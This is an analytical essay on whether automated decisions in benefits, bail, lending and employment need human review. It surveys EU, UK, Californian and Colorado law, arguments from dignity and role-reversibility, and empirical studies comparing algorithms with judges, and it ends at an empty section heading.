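The ICO wants the intervention to be a real review by someone with suitable training, the authority to change the result, and access to all the data the system used. The reviewer should also consider any new evidence from the person. Organisations should record how each review was done and watch for frequent reversals, which may point to a fault in the system. Organisations normally have one month to respond, or up to three for complex cases. Spot checks do not satisfy the requirement, because the affected person cannot start them.

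A benefits agency needs a law that authorises automatic denials under the EU rule, but under the British rule, an agency that does not rely on sensitive data can issue them first and review those that people challenge. Claimants then bear the effects of any delay.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Human review takes a decision outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must notify people, give them access to information about the decision and, in many cases, let them opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if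 it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from July 2027. The blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) sets out its terms. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it *primarily*, a human reviewer has to corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker gets a written notice afterwards. Penalties go up to $500 per violation, and only public authorities can enforce the law.

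The word "primarily" makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the decision. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon described a system that generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". The company replied that supervisors could override it. That would not be enough under SB 947, which requires the reviewer to find support for the system's output, not just have the power to reject it. But a reviewer could still look for that support in records that the same monitoring system produced, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on how strictly the state enforces it.

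Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 to implement the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the draft, the researcher Kerry Thornhill argues that naming a category of data does not help people challenge a decision. A rejected job applicant who learns that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer instead says that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can check the file or dispute how the employer counted. Thornhill also asks for records made at the time of the decision that show what the human decision-maker actually considered, and for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. Colorado has not adopted these proposals.

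### The EU's AI Act and the plan to rewrite Article 22

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness or job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

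These duties make oversight possible but do not ensure that anyone exercises it in a particular case. Biber, writing about the draft, doubted that the provision could achieve its purpose, because a person may detect only obvious failures in a system too complex to check. Experiments can test whether reviewers do better in practice.

Article 86 lets a person affected by an organisation's decision demand a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and of the role that one of these high-risk systems played in it. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be solely automated. The article therefore fills much of the gap that Metikoš identified, at least for the uses on the Act's list.

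The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 can have little effect before then because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

Article 22 may also change. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right "not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The conditions resemble the present exceptions, but the one on contracts would be easier to meet, because automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. People would still be able to obtain human intervention and contest decisions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments,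 agreed its position on the data protection package on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing article stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt a common text.

### A clerk who approves 99% of outputs

Suppose the benefits agency with 10,000 denials, 2,000 of them wrong, employs a clerk to confirm each denial before it goes out. The clerk spends ten seconds on each file and confirms 99% of the denials. Reviewing all the files takes about 28 hours, compared with 2,500 hours at fifteen minutes a file. Even if all 100 of the clerk's overrides are right, 1,900 wrong denials remain.

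The approval rate alone does not prove that the review is a sham, because a careful reviewer would also approve about 99% of outputs from a system that was right 99% of the time. The speed is stronger evidence, because ten seconds might be enough to see that a claimant is below a statutory minimum age, but not to read an employment history and compare it with the system's findings. After the Uber ruling, the agency would also need evidence such as notes of what the clerk consulted or examples of claimants whose answers changed the result. A protocol requiring clerks to examine every file would not be enough.

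The table shows how the main rules would probably treat this clerk. For the two Californian rules, the clerk instead works for a private employer and approves dismissals.

| Rule | Does the approval count as human involvement? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, since the clerk has no real influence on most results | The agency needs a law that authorises automatic denials and provides safeguards |
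| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably not | Most denials can go ahead, but claimants can demand information and a human review |
| California's privacy rules | Not without analysis of the output and other relevant information | The employer owes notice and access, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
| California's SB 947 | Not without corroboration from other information | The employer may not use the output to dismiss anyone |
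| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The article sets no test for individual approvals | The provider must make effective oversight possible |

If an outside company supplied the system, claimants could also argue from SCHUFA. An agency that follows a supplier's score in 99% of cases seems to draw strongly on it, in which case producing the score could itself be the automated decision. But the Court's ruling concerned contracts, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to public benefits.

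If the agency gave the clerk fifteen minutes per file, full access to the evidence and authority to reverse the result, the decisions would no longer be solely automated. They might be better, but under the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, claimants would lose the GDPR's right to an explanation of the system's logic. British claimants would lose the safeguards in Article 22C. Claimants could still bring ordinary administrative appeals. But if a misleading score led the clerk to make a mistake, a claimant might find it harder to discover the cause than if no one had reviewed the file.

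## Whether a decision by a person is owed for its own sake

The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions however accurate they are, which suggests that a decision by a person has some value apart from correcting errors. Lawyers and philosophers often defend this idea in terms of dignity. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. An institution making a serious decision about someone should treat them as a person who can answer for themselves, by explaining what they did or disputing what it believes about them.
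2. Answering requires a listener who can understand and respond.
3. Machines are not such listeners.
4. A purely automated decision therefore wrongs the person, even if it is correct.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), the argument's main critic, finds no general basis for such a right. He considers decisions that a state makes in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. He also argues that human review often adds errors, but the dignity argument is supposed to hold whatever the effect on accuracy.

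### Treating people as able to answer

One defence of the first step is psychological. People need to explain and justify what they do, and an institution that gives them no chance to do so damages their sense of self-worth. Another is political. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, whom Huq discusses, holds that citizens exercise moral responsibility as equals when they take part in decisions about themselves, and that the law's claim to their allegiance depends on this.

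Huq replies that the law seldom protects participation for its own sake. Legislatures change people's rights without hearing from each person, and the US Supreme Court turns away cases without giving reasons. Criminal defendants may speak for themselves, but lawyers usually speak for them, so Huq thinks the law protects the choice of a representative. He also finds "dignity" too vague to settle much, citing a survey that found Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses.

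These examples narrow the first step more than they refute it. A statute applies to everyone, but a refusal of benefits may depend on what the agency believes one claimant did, and she may know more about that than anyone else. A defendant whose lawyer speaks for her still has her side put to the court. Huq himself treats existing practice as only a rough guide to moral weight. He admits he may have no complete response to Allan, although he does not find the claim about allegiance compelling.

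His point about fixed rules is harder to answer. If a statute sets minimum past earnings and the claimant's earnings record is correct, nothing she says can change the result. She can dispute the record or the lawfulness of the rule, but after that a hearing would only let her express herself. The case for listening is much stronger when the decision depends on judgement, as it does when the question is whether she had good cause to leave her job.

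### What listening requires

In a weak sense, a listener is anything that takes in a person's reasons and changes the result when those reasons are good. The strong sense also requires understanding what the decision means to the person and responding as a fellow member of their community.

If the weak sense is enough, people need an effective way to present their reasons, and a machine might provide one. Huq points out that the best explanation of a complex model may come from other software, since a human reviewer might not understand the model either. He says what remains is a "raw and unreasoned need for a human interlocutor", which may be a habit the next generation will not share. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq in The Regulatory Review, similarly suggests that the public may one day demand decisions by AI.

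That prediction may be right, but people can also get used to being ignored, so it would not settle what institutions owe them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) defend something closer to the strong sense in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed human judgement with machines fail to account for. This is a reason to doubt that a lower error rate is all that matters, though it does not show that every official weighs these considerations in every case.

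### Judges who could be judged

Many automated systems do not listen even in the weak sense. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, was designed without a place for an applicant's explanation. But a language model can read a claimant's statement, respond to each point and revise its recommendation. So the claim that machines cannot listen can hold for all machines only in the strong sense.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give the main defence of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be people who could find themselves judged. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", which makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine never faces the process it applies or suffers its effects. On their account, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also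 has robot defendants. The objection is meant to hold even if machines produce better results than people on every measure.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility, the requirement that a judge could be in the defendant's place, is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, if the requirement is meant to make judges careful with their power, there may be other ways to secure careful judgements. Defenders of role-reversibility therefore need to identify an end that only a judge who meets the requirement can serve.

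Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, hold that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But even if defendants have no right to mercy, they could have a right to a judge who can show it, just as they can have a right to appeal without a right to win.

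A more serious difficulty is that role-reversibility, though a good argument for keeping human jurors, is a rather weak one for keeping human credit officers. Mercy matters most in punishment, where a judge can reduce a deserved sentence, and a lender refusing credit is not punishing anyone. Officials with secure jobs may also have little prospect of needing the benefits they refuse.

### What the argument supports

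Even if the first three steps are sound, the conclusion goes too far, because they require only that a person listen to the claimant, not that this person make the first decision. A claimant refused by a machine could still appeal to a person who can respond to her and change the result. British law now takes this approach for most solely automated decisions, though it works badly when the harm is immediate.

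The argument also applies to human decisions in which nobody listens. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each file before confirming a denial does no better than a machine that sends out denials no person has read.

Huq goes further and argues that a human decision may be less dignified than an automated one. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in minutes and might dislike her. He mentions that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is a good objection to compulsory interviews, but not to letting people choose whether to have one. Someone who dreads the interview can decline it, but someone who wants to be heard cannot get a hearing unless the agency offers it.

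Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common standards of performance. That would help people whom a bad system has misjudged, but not someone who was correctly refused and complains that nobody listened. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, but rather than Huq's right proposes legal mechanisms that foster affected people's agency and do not rely only on humans in the loop.

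### Two agencies with the same errors

Suppose two benefits agencies each deny 10,000 claims, and both wrongly deny the same 2,000 people. One sends a letter. The other gives every claimant a ten-minute hearing before the denial takes effect, and an official responds to what the claimant says. If all the outcomes are the same, does the agency that holds hearings treat people better?

Whether the hearing gave claimants anything depends on whether the official could have changed the result. If not, the hearing was a pretence, and inviting people to argue a case they cannot win may be worse than writing to them. If the official could have changed it, the outcomes match only because none of the 2,000 happened to say anything that exposed the mistake. A good reason would still have counted in these claimants' favour, which was not true for the others.

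Much of that advantage is protection against error, which did not help anyone this time. To judge whether a hearing has value of its own, one has to set this protection aside and look at the reply the claimant receives. A claimant who says she was ill, and learns why illness makes no difference under the rule, gets an answer to her own account of her case. That seems worth having, especially when the agency has judged her conduct.

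However, the value of a hearing in itself does not justify unlimited staff time. The hearings take about 1,667 hours. At fifteen minutes a file, officials could use that time to review 6,667 denials, of which about 1,333 would be wrong. If careful review caught even half of these errors, more than 600 people would get money they were entitled to. Few claimants would prefer that the agency spend the time on hearings that did not change any decisions.

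### A machine and a rushed clerk

Suppose a woman leaves her job and claims unemployment benefit, which the law allows only if she had good cause to leave. She writes that a new shift pattern left nobody to look after her father. A clerk with five minutes per file skims the opening and refuses the claim. A machine reads the whole statement, asks whether she requested different hours, compares her answer with earlier rulings and explains its conclusion. It weighs reasons of this kind better than the clerk.

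The machine listened to her only in the weak sense, and the clerk listened in neither sense. The clerk might one day be in her position, but this didn't help her because he barely considered it. An agency therefore cannot meet a duty to listen by employing a person who has no time to listen. Someone who believes in human judgement should ask for a clerk with more time. If the agency cannot afford that for every claim, letting the machine decide first and then giving a proper human hearing to anyone who wants one would respect the argument better than using a rushed clerk. A person would also still be answerable for the contested decisions.

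Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals comes close to this example. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), software drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee signs or revises it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the state agency then investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing takes much less effort. Claimants do get a hearing, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript. Unless the referee who signs also heard the case, the software may be the only thing that has processed everything the claimant said.

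### What affected people value

Research on procedural justice, much of it by Tom Tyler, suggests that people care how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even an unfavourable decision when the authority explains it in a way that conveys neutrality, voice and respect. The effect on behaviour is less certain. Huq cites Tyler's evidence that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to obey the law afterwards, but notes that Nagin and Telep challenged that evidence in 2017.

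There are two main explanations for why people value having a say. They may want to influence the outcome, or they may take the chance to speak as a sign of standing and respect. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested these predictions in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). They recruited 1,919 American job seekers online and asked each to make eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%), and which of four other features they offered. The table gives the average effect of each change on the probability that a job seeker chose a system.

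| Change to the hiring system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
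| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

If people valued an appeal only because it can correct errors, its effect should have been much larger at a 30% error rate than at 10%, since there would be three times as many errors to correct. The effect hardly changed. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any shift of less than five points as negligible, and the shift in the appeal's effect was negligible even under a stricter three-point threshold. The effect of human involvement did not grow either and was somewhat smaller at the highest error rate.

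This is evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction explanation, but it does not show that applicants were thinking of respect. The survey included no information about how well the appeals worked, so applicants may have trusted them less when the system made more mistakes. The lowest error rate was 10%, which still leaves many errors to correct. The choices were also hypothetical, and the extra features required no time or effort from applicants.

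The result for screening is puzzling if applicants wanted a person to hear them. Screening by AI was nearly as popular as having a human decide every case, even though no human considers the applicants the AI rejects. Some respondents may have reacted to the presence of a human without working out whether that person would ever see their application.

An earlier experiment found no such benefit from human oversight. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) showed 267 participants a fictional process for deciding holiday or home loans, with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel more fairly informed. There was no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement, and exploratory analyses suggested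 it may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Participants could give low ratings to their voice and their influence over the outcome even when an appeal was available.

The two experiments are compatible. Failing to detect an effect among 267 people does not show that there is none. Wang and colleagues point out that the human in their study made the decision, whereas in the loan study the human supervised the system. They also asked people to choose between systems, while Yurrita and colleagues asked people to rate fairness.

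Interviews give a more practical picture of what people want. Yurrita and a different team interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them about contesting decisions by public AI systems. The participants asked for cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and a proper allocation of responsibility.

### Perceived fairness and actual fairness

None of these results shows that decisions by people are fairer. They show what people believe about a procedure, often from a short description, and those beliefs can be wrong. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. When a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation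 and kept the final say, the gap disappeared, even if the human's scrutiny was minimal. (It closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.)

The dignity argument calls for someone who really listens, so a court could not satisfy it by having a judge glance at each printout from an automated system. That could be enough if perceived fairness were the test, since a claimant may leave a hearing satisfied with an official who had made up his mind before she spoke.

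People's views also depend on what they are asked and what they stand to gain. In two earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people generally saw human judges as fairer, but in some circumstances rated a robot court no lower. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Participants still rated the humans' decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness.

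Perceptions still matter to an institution that needs cooperation. Abiri defines legitimacy as the belief, among those subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully, and points out that a system can perform well and still lack it. Claimants who distrust an agency may not supply the information it needs or challenge its mistakes. A survey can reveal that distrust, but finding out whether officials listen requires checking what they read, how long they spend on a case, and whether a claimant's reasons ever change the result.

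## The case for minimising human involvement

Under the dignity argument, an institution could still let a system make the first decision. Some researchers go further and argue that people should handle as few individual cases as possible. They claim that statistical rules predict at least as well as unaided human judgement, and that people decide similar cases differently. They also claim that an institution can measure a fault in a rule and fix it for everyone at once, whereas individual review is slow, expensive and unevenly used. If all of this is true, adding a person to every decision costs money and may well make the decisions worse.

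Minimising human involvement can mean several things:

- **Full automation:** the system decides, and nobody reconsiders the result.
- **Automation with appeal only:** the system decides every case first, and a person looks at the ones that people challenge.
- **Automation under human-set rules and regular audits:** people set the rule and test samples of decisions, but do not review each case.

An institution can combine the last two. The evidence for the four claims supports some of these arrangements much better than others.

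### Formulas against unaided judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of the studies, a formula did at least as well as the experts. Grove and Meehl later described the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information informally, sometimes after talking to colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the information into an answer.

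*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods performed about equally well, which is still a reason to use mechanical prediction if it is cheaper.

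Much of the older evidence on predicting crime was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal decisions as a stand-in for human predictions, although a judge who jails someone may be punishing them rather than predicting another offence. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in their meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, by including only direct comparisons between tools and people. Across 31 studies with 45,673 judgements, they found that the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than people did. The result held after they accounted for weaknesses in the studies.

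A tool can predict better than people do and still be inaccurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on judges and algorithms (*Man and Machine*, 2026) cites scores of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used in bail decisions. The score is the probability that a tool assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who goes on to misbehave than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a tool that scores 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

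### The New York bail study

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to make the same prediction, then simulated letting it choose whom to jail. The study counted mainly failures to appear in court as "crime". By that measure, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

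Any such simulation is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the record leaves out. Lenders have the same problem, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

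Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem because cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge, who sees similar people, releases 80. The researchers can observe how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They can therefore count the ten the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, without guessing any outcomes. This kind of comparison showed that strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest people.

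The comparison cannot cover people whom even lenient judges jail, so the headline figures also depend on assumptions about them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Rambachan's reanalysis of the same data, which used weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Having an algorithm decide the cases where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but whether it should decide every case depended on one's policy preferences. This is good evidence that an algorithm can beat some judges on some cases, but weaker evidence for removing judges altogether.

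### A trial the judge won

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without payment or require cash bail. In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, following the recommendation automatically would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did alone. For predictions of violent offences, it would also have led to more mistakes overall.

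The study could reach this conclusion despite the missing outcomes because they matter only where the judge and the PSA disagree. A simplified version of the calculation shows how. The judge decided 943 of the cases without seeing the PSA and agreed with it in 659. The judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and required cash from 89 whom the PSA would have released. Let *m* be the number of the 195 who were then arrested for a violent offence, and *u* the unknown number of the 89 who would have been if released. The PSA's errors minus the judge's errors are

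(195 − *m*) + *u* − *m* − (89 − *u*) = 106 − 2*m* + 2*u*.

About 5% of defendants in the trial were arrested for a new violent offence. If that rate held among the 195, *m* would be about 10. The PSA would then make 86 more errors than the judge even in its best case, where *u* is 0.

The calculation treats an unnecessary demand for bail and a missed violent offence as equally bad. If a missed offence counts ten times as much, the difference becomes 106 − 11*m* + 11*u*, which could be slightly below zero or far above it, so the data no longer show whether the judge or the PSA did better. Equal weights also favour leniency, because violent offences were so rare that releasing everybody would have produced fewer errors than either the judge or the PSA. The judge may therefore have done better by being more lenient rather than by distinguishing more accurately between defendants.

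Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in 2024, and it too did worse than the judge. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

### Like cases, different decisions

Even if people and formulas were equally accurate on average, people would be less consistent. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. In one insurance company they describe, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. The book separates noise from bias, the average error that the judgements share, with a standard equation:

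mean squared error = bias² + noise².

A formula always gives the same answer for the same data, so it has no noise of this kind. If its bias is no worse than that of the people it replaces, its total error is smaller. This may help explain an odd finding from New York, where an algorithm trained only to imitate judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. It could copy their general approach without the variation from case to case.

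Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for inconsistency in 22,361 bail cases heard by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In cases with similar recorded facts, decisions by the same magistrate agreed 76% of the time, while decisions by different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Cases with similar records may differ in the courtroom, but that affects both figures, so the gap between them is more convincing than either figure alone. Some disagreements followed a clear pattern. For defendants aged 24 or under who were charged with assaulting a family member and had at most one earlier warrant, models of two magistrates' decisions predicted opposite outcomes in 305 of 326 cases.

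Differences between places can be even larger. In Dane County, the judge deciding without the PSA released 75% of arrestees without cash bail, and the PSA recommended release for 64%. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later trial in four Utah counties, where judges without the PSA released only 18% and the PSA recommended release for 66%. The two groups of defendants were different, and each place sets its own formula for turning scores into recommendations, but it is hard to believe that the defendants differed as much as the judges did.

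### Facts outside the record

Consistency is a virtue only if the cases really are alike. In the standard counterexample, which Meehl himself gave, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise.

"Broken-leg" cases, where the data miss or misstate a fact that matters to the decision, were common in Harris County. In about 18% of cases, none of the best simple models of a magistrate could reproduce the ruling. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 such cases and found an error or a gap in the data in every one. One form had boxes ticked for two kinds of bond that a person cannot receive together. In another case, the database showed a missed court date, but the defendant explained that he had been in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him.

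The 18% suggests how often a bail decision may depend on information missing from the county's database. It is not an error rate for automated bail, because these models imitate magistrates and do not predict what defendants will do. A county could add some of the missing facts, such as custody in other places, but it cannot create a field for everything that might matter. This is a serious objection to full automation, but a weaker one to automation with an appeal, where the defendant can supply the missing fact, though even a few days' wait is a real loss for someone in jail.

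### Predicting the wrong thing

An algorithm can accurately predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The system predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

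Crime prediction has a similar problem, because most studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on where the police spend their time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies that use missed court dates more, since courts record these themselves. Smart Check's training labels were also a proxy, since "investigation worthy" meant that a caseworker had thought the case worth investigating.

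Imai and colleagues raise a deeper objection. A risk score predicts what will happen if the court releases someone without bail, but the court needs to know what bail would change. Their paper distinguishes four kinds of defendant: those who would be rearrested with or without bail, those who would not be rearrested in either case, those who would be rearrested only without bail, and those who would be rearrested only with it. Two defendants may both have a 40% risk if released without bail, and so receive the same score. If bail would lower the first person's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 40%, there is a case for imposing it only on the first.

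Estimating the effect of bail is harder than estimating risk, because each defendant experiences only one decision. Imai and colleagues have to assume that they observed everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. They consider this plausible in Utah, where judges worked from files that the researchers also obtained. Even then, the best policy changed with the weight given to avoiding bail, new crimes and unnecessary restrictions, which people have to choose.

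Defenders of automation can answer that human judges use proxies too. In New York, judges treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the current charge was serious, and released high-risk ones when it was minor. No judge had to write that rule down, but a system's designers must specify what it predicts, which lets others object. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to make its system predict a measure that included health instead of cost alone, and the bias fell by 84%. Changing the system was much easier than retraining thousands of doctors would have been.

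### Finding a fault once

Probably the best argument for automation is that a single correction can repair many wrong decisions. Suppose that 600 of the benefits agency's 2,000 wrong denials happen because the software ignores earnings from a second job. In a random sample of 150 denials, auditors would expect to find about nine of these, which is enough to identify the cause. The agency can then correct the software, rerun all 10,000 claims and pay the 600 people, including those who never complained. If 50 clerks had made 600 unrelated mistakes, no single correction would fix them all.

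But a shared rule repeats its mistake in every similar case until someone notices, as happened in Robodebt. It can also remove second chances. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.8% of sound applicants. If they use the same score and threshold, all three refuse the same 20%. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the PSA with identical scoring, so an error in the scores would affect defendants in all of them, although local formulas might reduce the effect. Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since people share prejudices, but they are rarely as uniform as those of a common score.

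How much this matters depends on what audits can detect. They are good at finding frequent faults and differences in error rates between groups. They are much worse at finding the following:

- **Rare faults.** If a fault affects one denial in 1,000, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including even one example.
- **Wrong proxies.** An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the hospital system. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had data on patients' health.
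- **Missing outcomes.** A bank can count the borrowers who default but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random few, at some expense. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random.
- **Facts that never reached the file.** Auditors who recheck the recorded data will not discover that a defendant missed court because he was in custody, unless they contact him.

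An appeal can reveal an error caused by a missing fact in a single case, because the affected person often knows that fact. Audits and appeals therefore complement each other. Even this arrangement needs people with the authority to change the rule and reopen old decisions, because otherwise neither audits nor appeals do any good.

### What American law would allow

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that responsible use of machine learning by US government agencies can fit within existing law. Congress can delegate decisions to an agency if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide them. An algorithm needs a precise objective, which officials can set to match that principle. Agencies can also meet demands for transparency by disclosing the objective and test results, even if nobody can describe every step of the calculation.

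Proponents of minimising human involvement base their argument about fair procedure on the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials do, the second factor favours the algorithm. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but the agency has to show that the algorithm is more accurate, which is difficult where outcome data are missing or the algorithm predicts only a proxy for the outcome of interest.

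In Mathews v. Eldridge, the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards and recover the money if he won. That reasoning may allow an agency to omit prior review if it offers a good appeal, but it gives little support to a system in which nobody ever reconsiders the result. European agencies face separate restrictions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

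### The price of individual review

Reviewing all the benefits agency's denials would take 2,500 hours, or 25,000 if the agency issued ten times as many. An audit of 150 files, at two hours each, would take 300 hours in either case. Individual reviewers can also have little information to work from. In Utah, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, which usually contained a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and nothing from the defendant or a lawyer. Where people have to request a review, those with little time, poor English or no adviser are less likely to get one.

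These are good reasons not to review everything, but cost alone is a weak argument when each mistake is serious. At $50 an hour, the 2,500 hours would cost $125,000. If each wrongly denied claimant is owed $3,000, a review that caught only half of the 2,000 errors would get claimants $3 million. Even a review that caught one error in twenty would get them $300,000. Because the agency pays for the review but the claimants benefit, an agency that looks only at its own budget will review too little. The staff time is easy to justify if reviewers find a reasonable share of the errors without adding many of their own.

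## Whether a person checking each decision catches the errors

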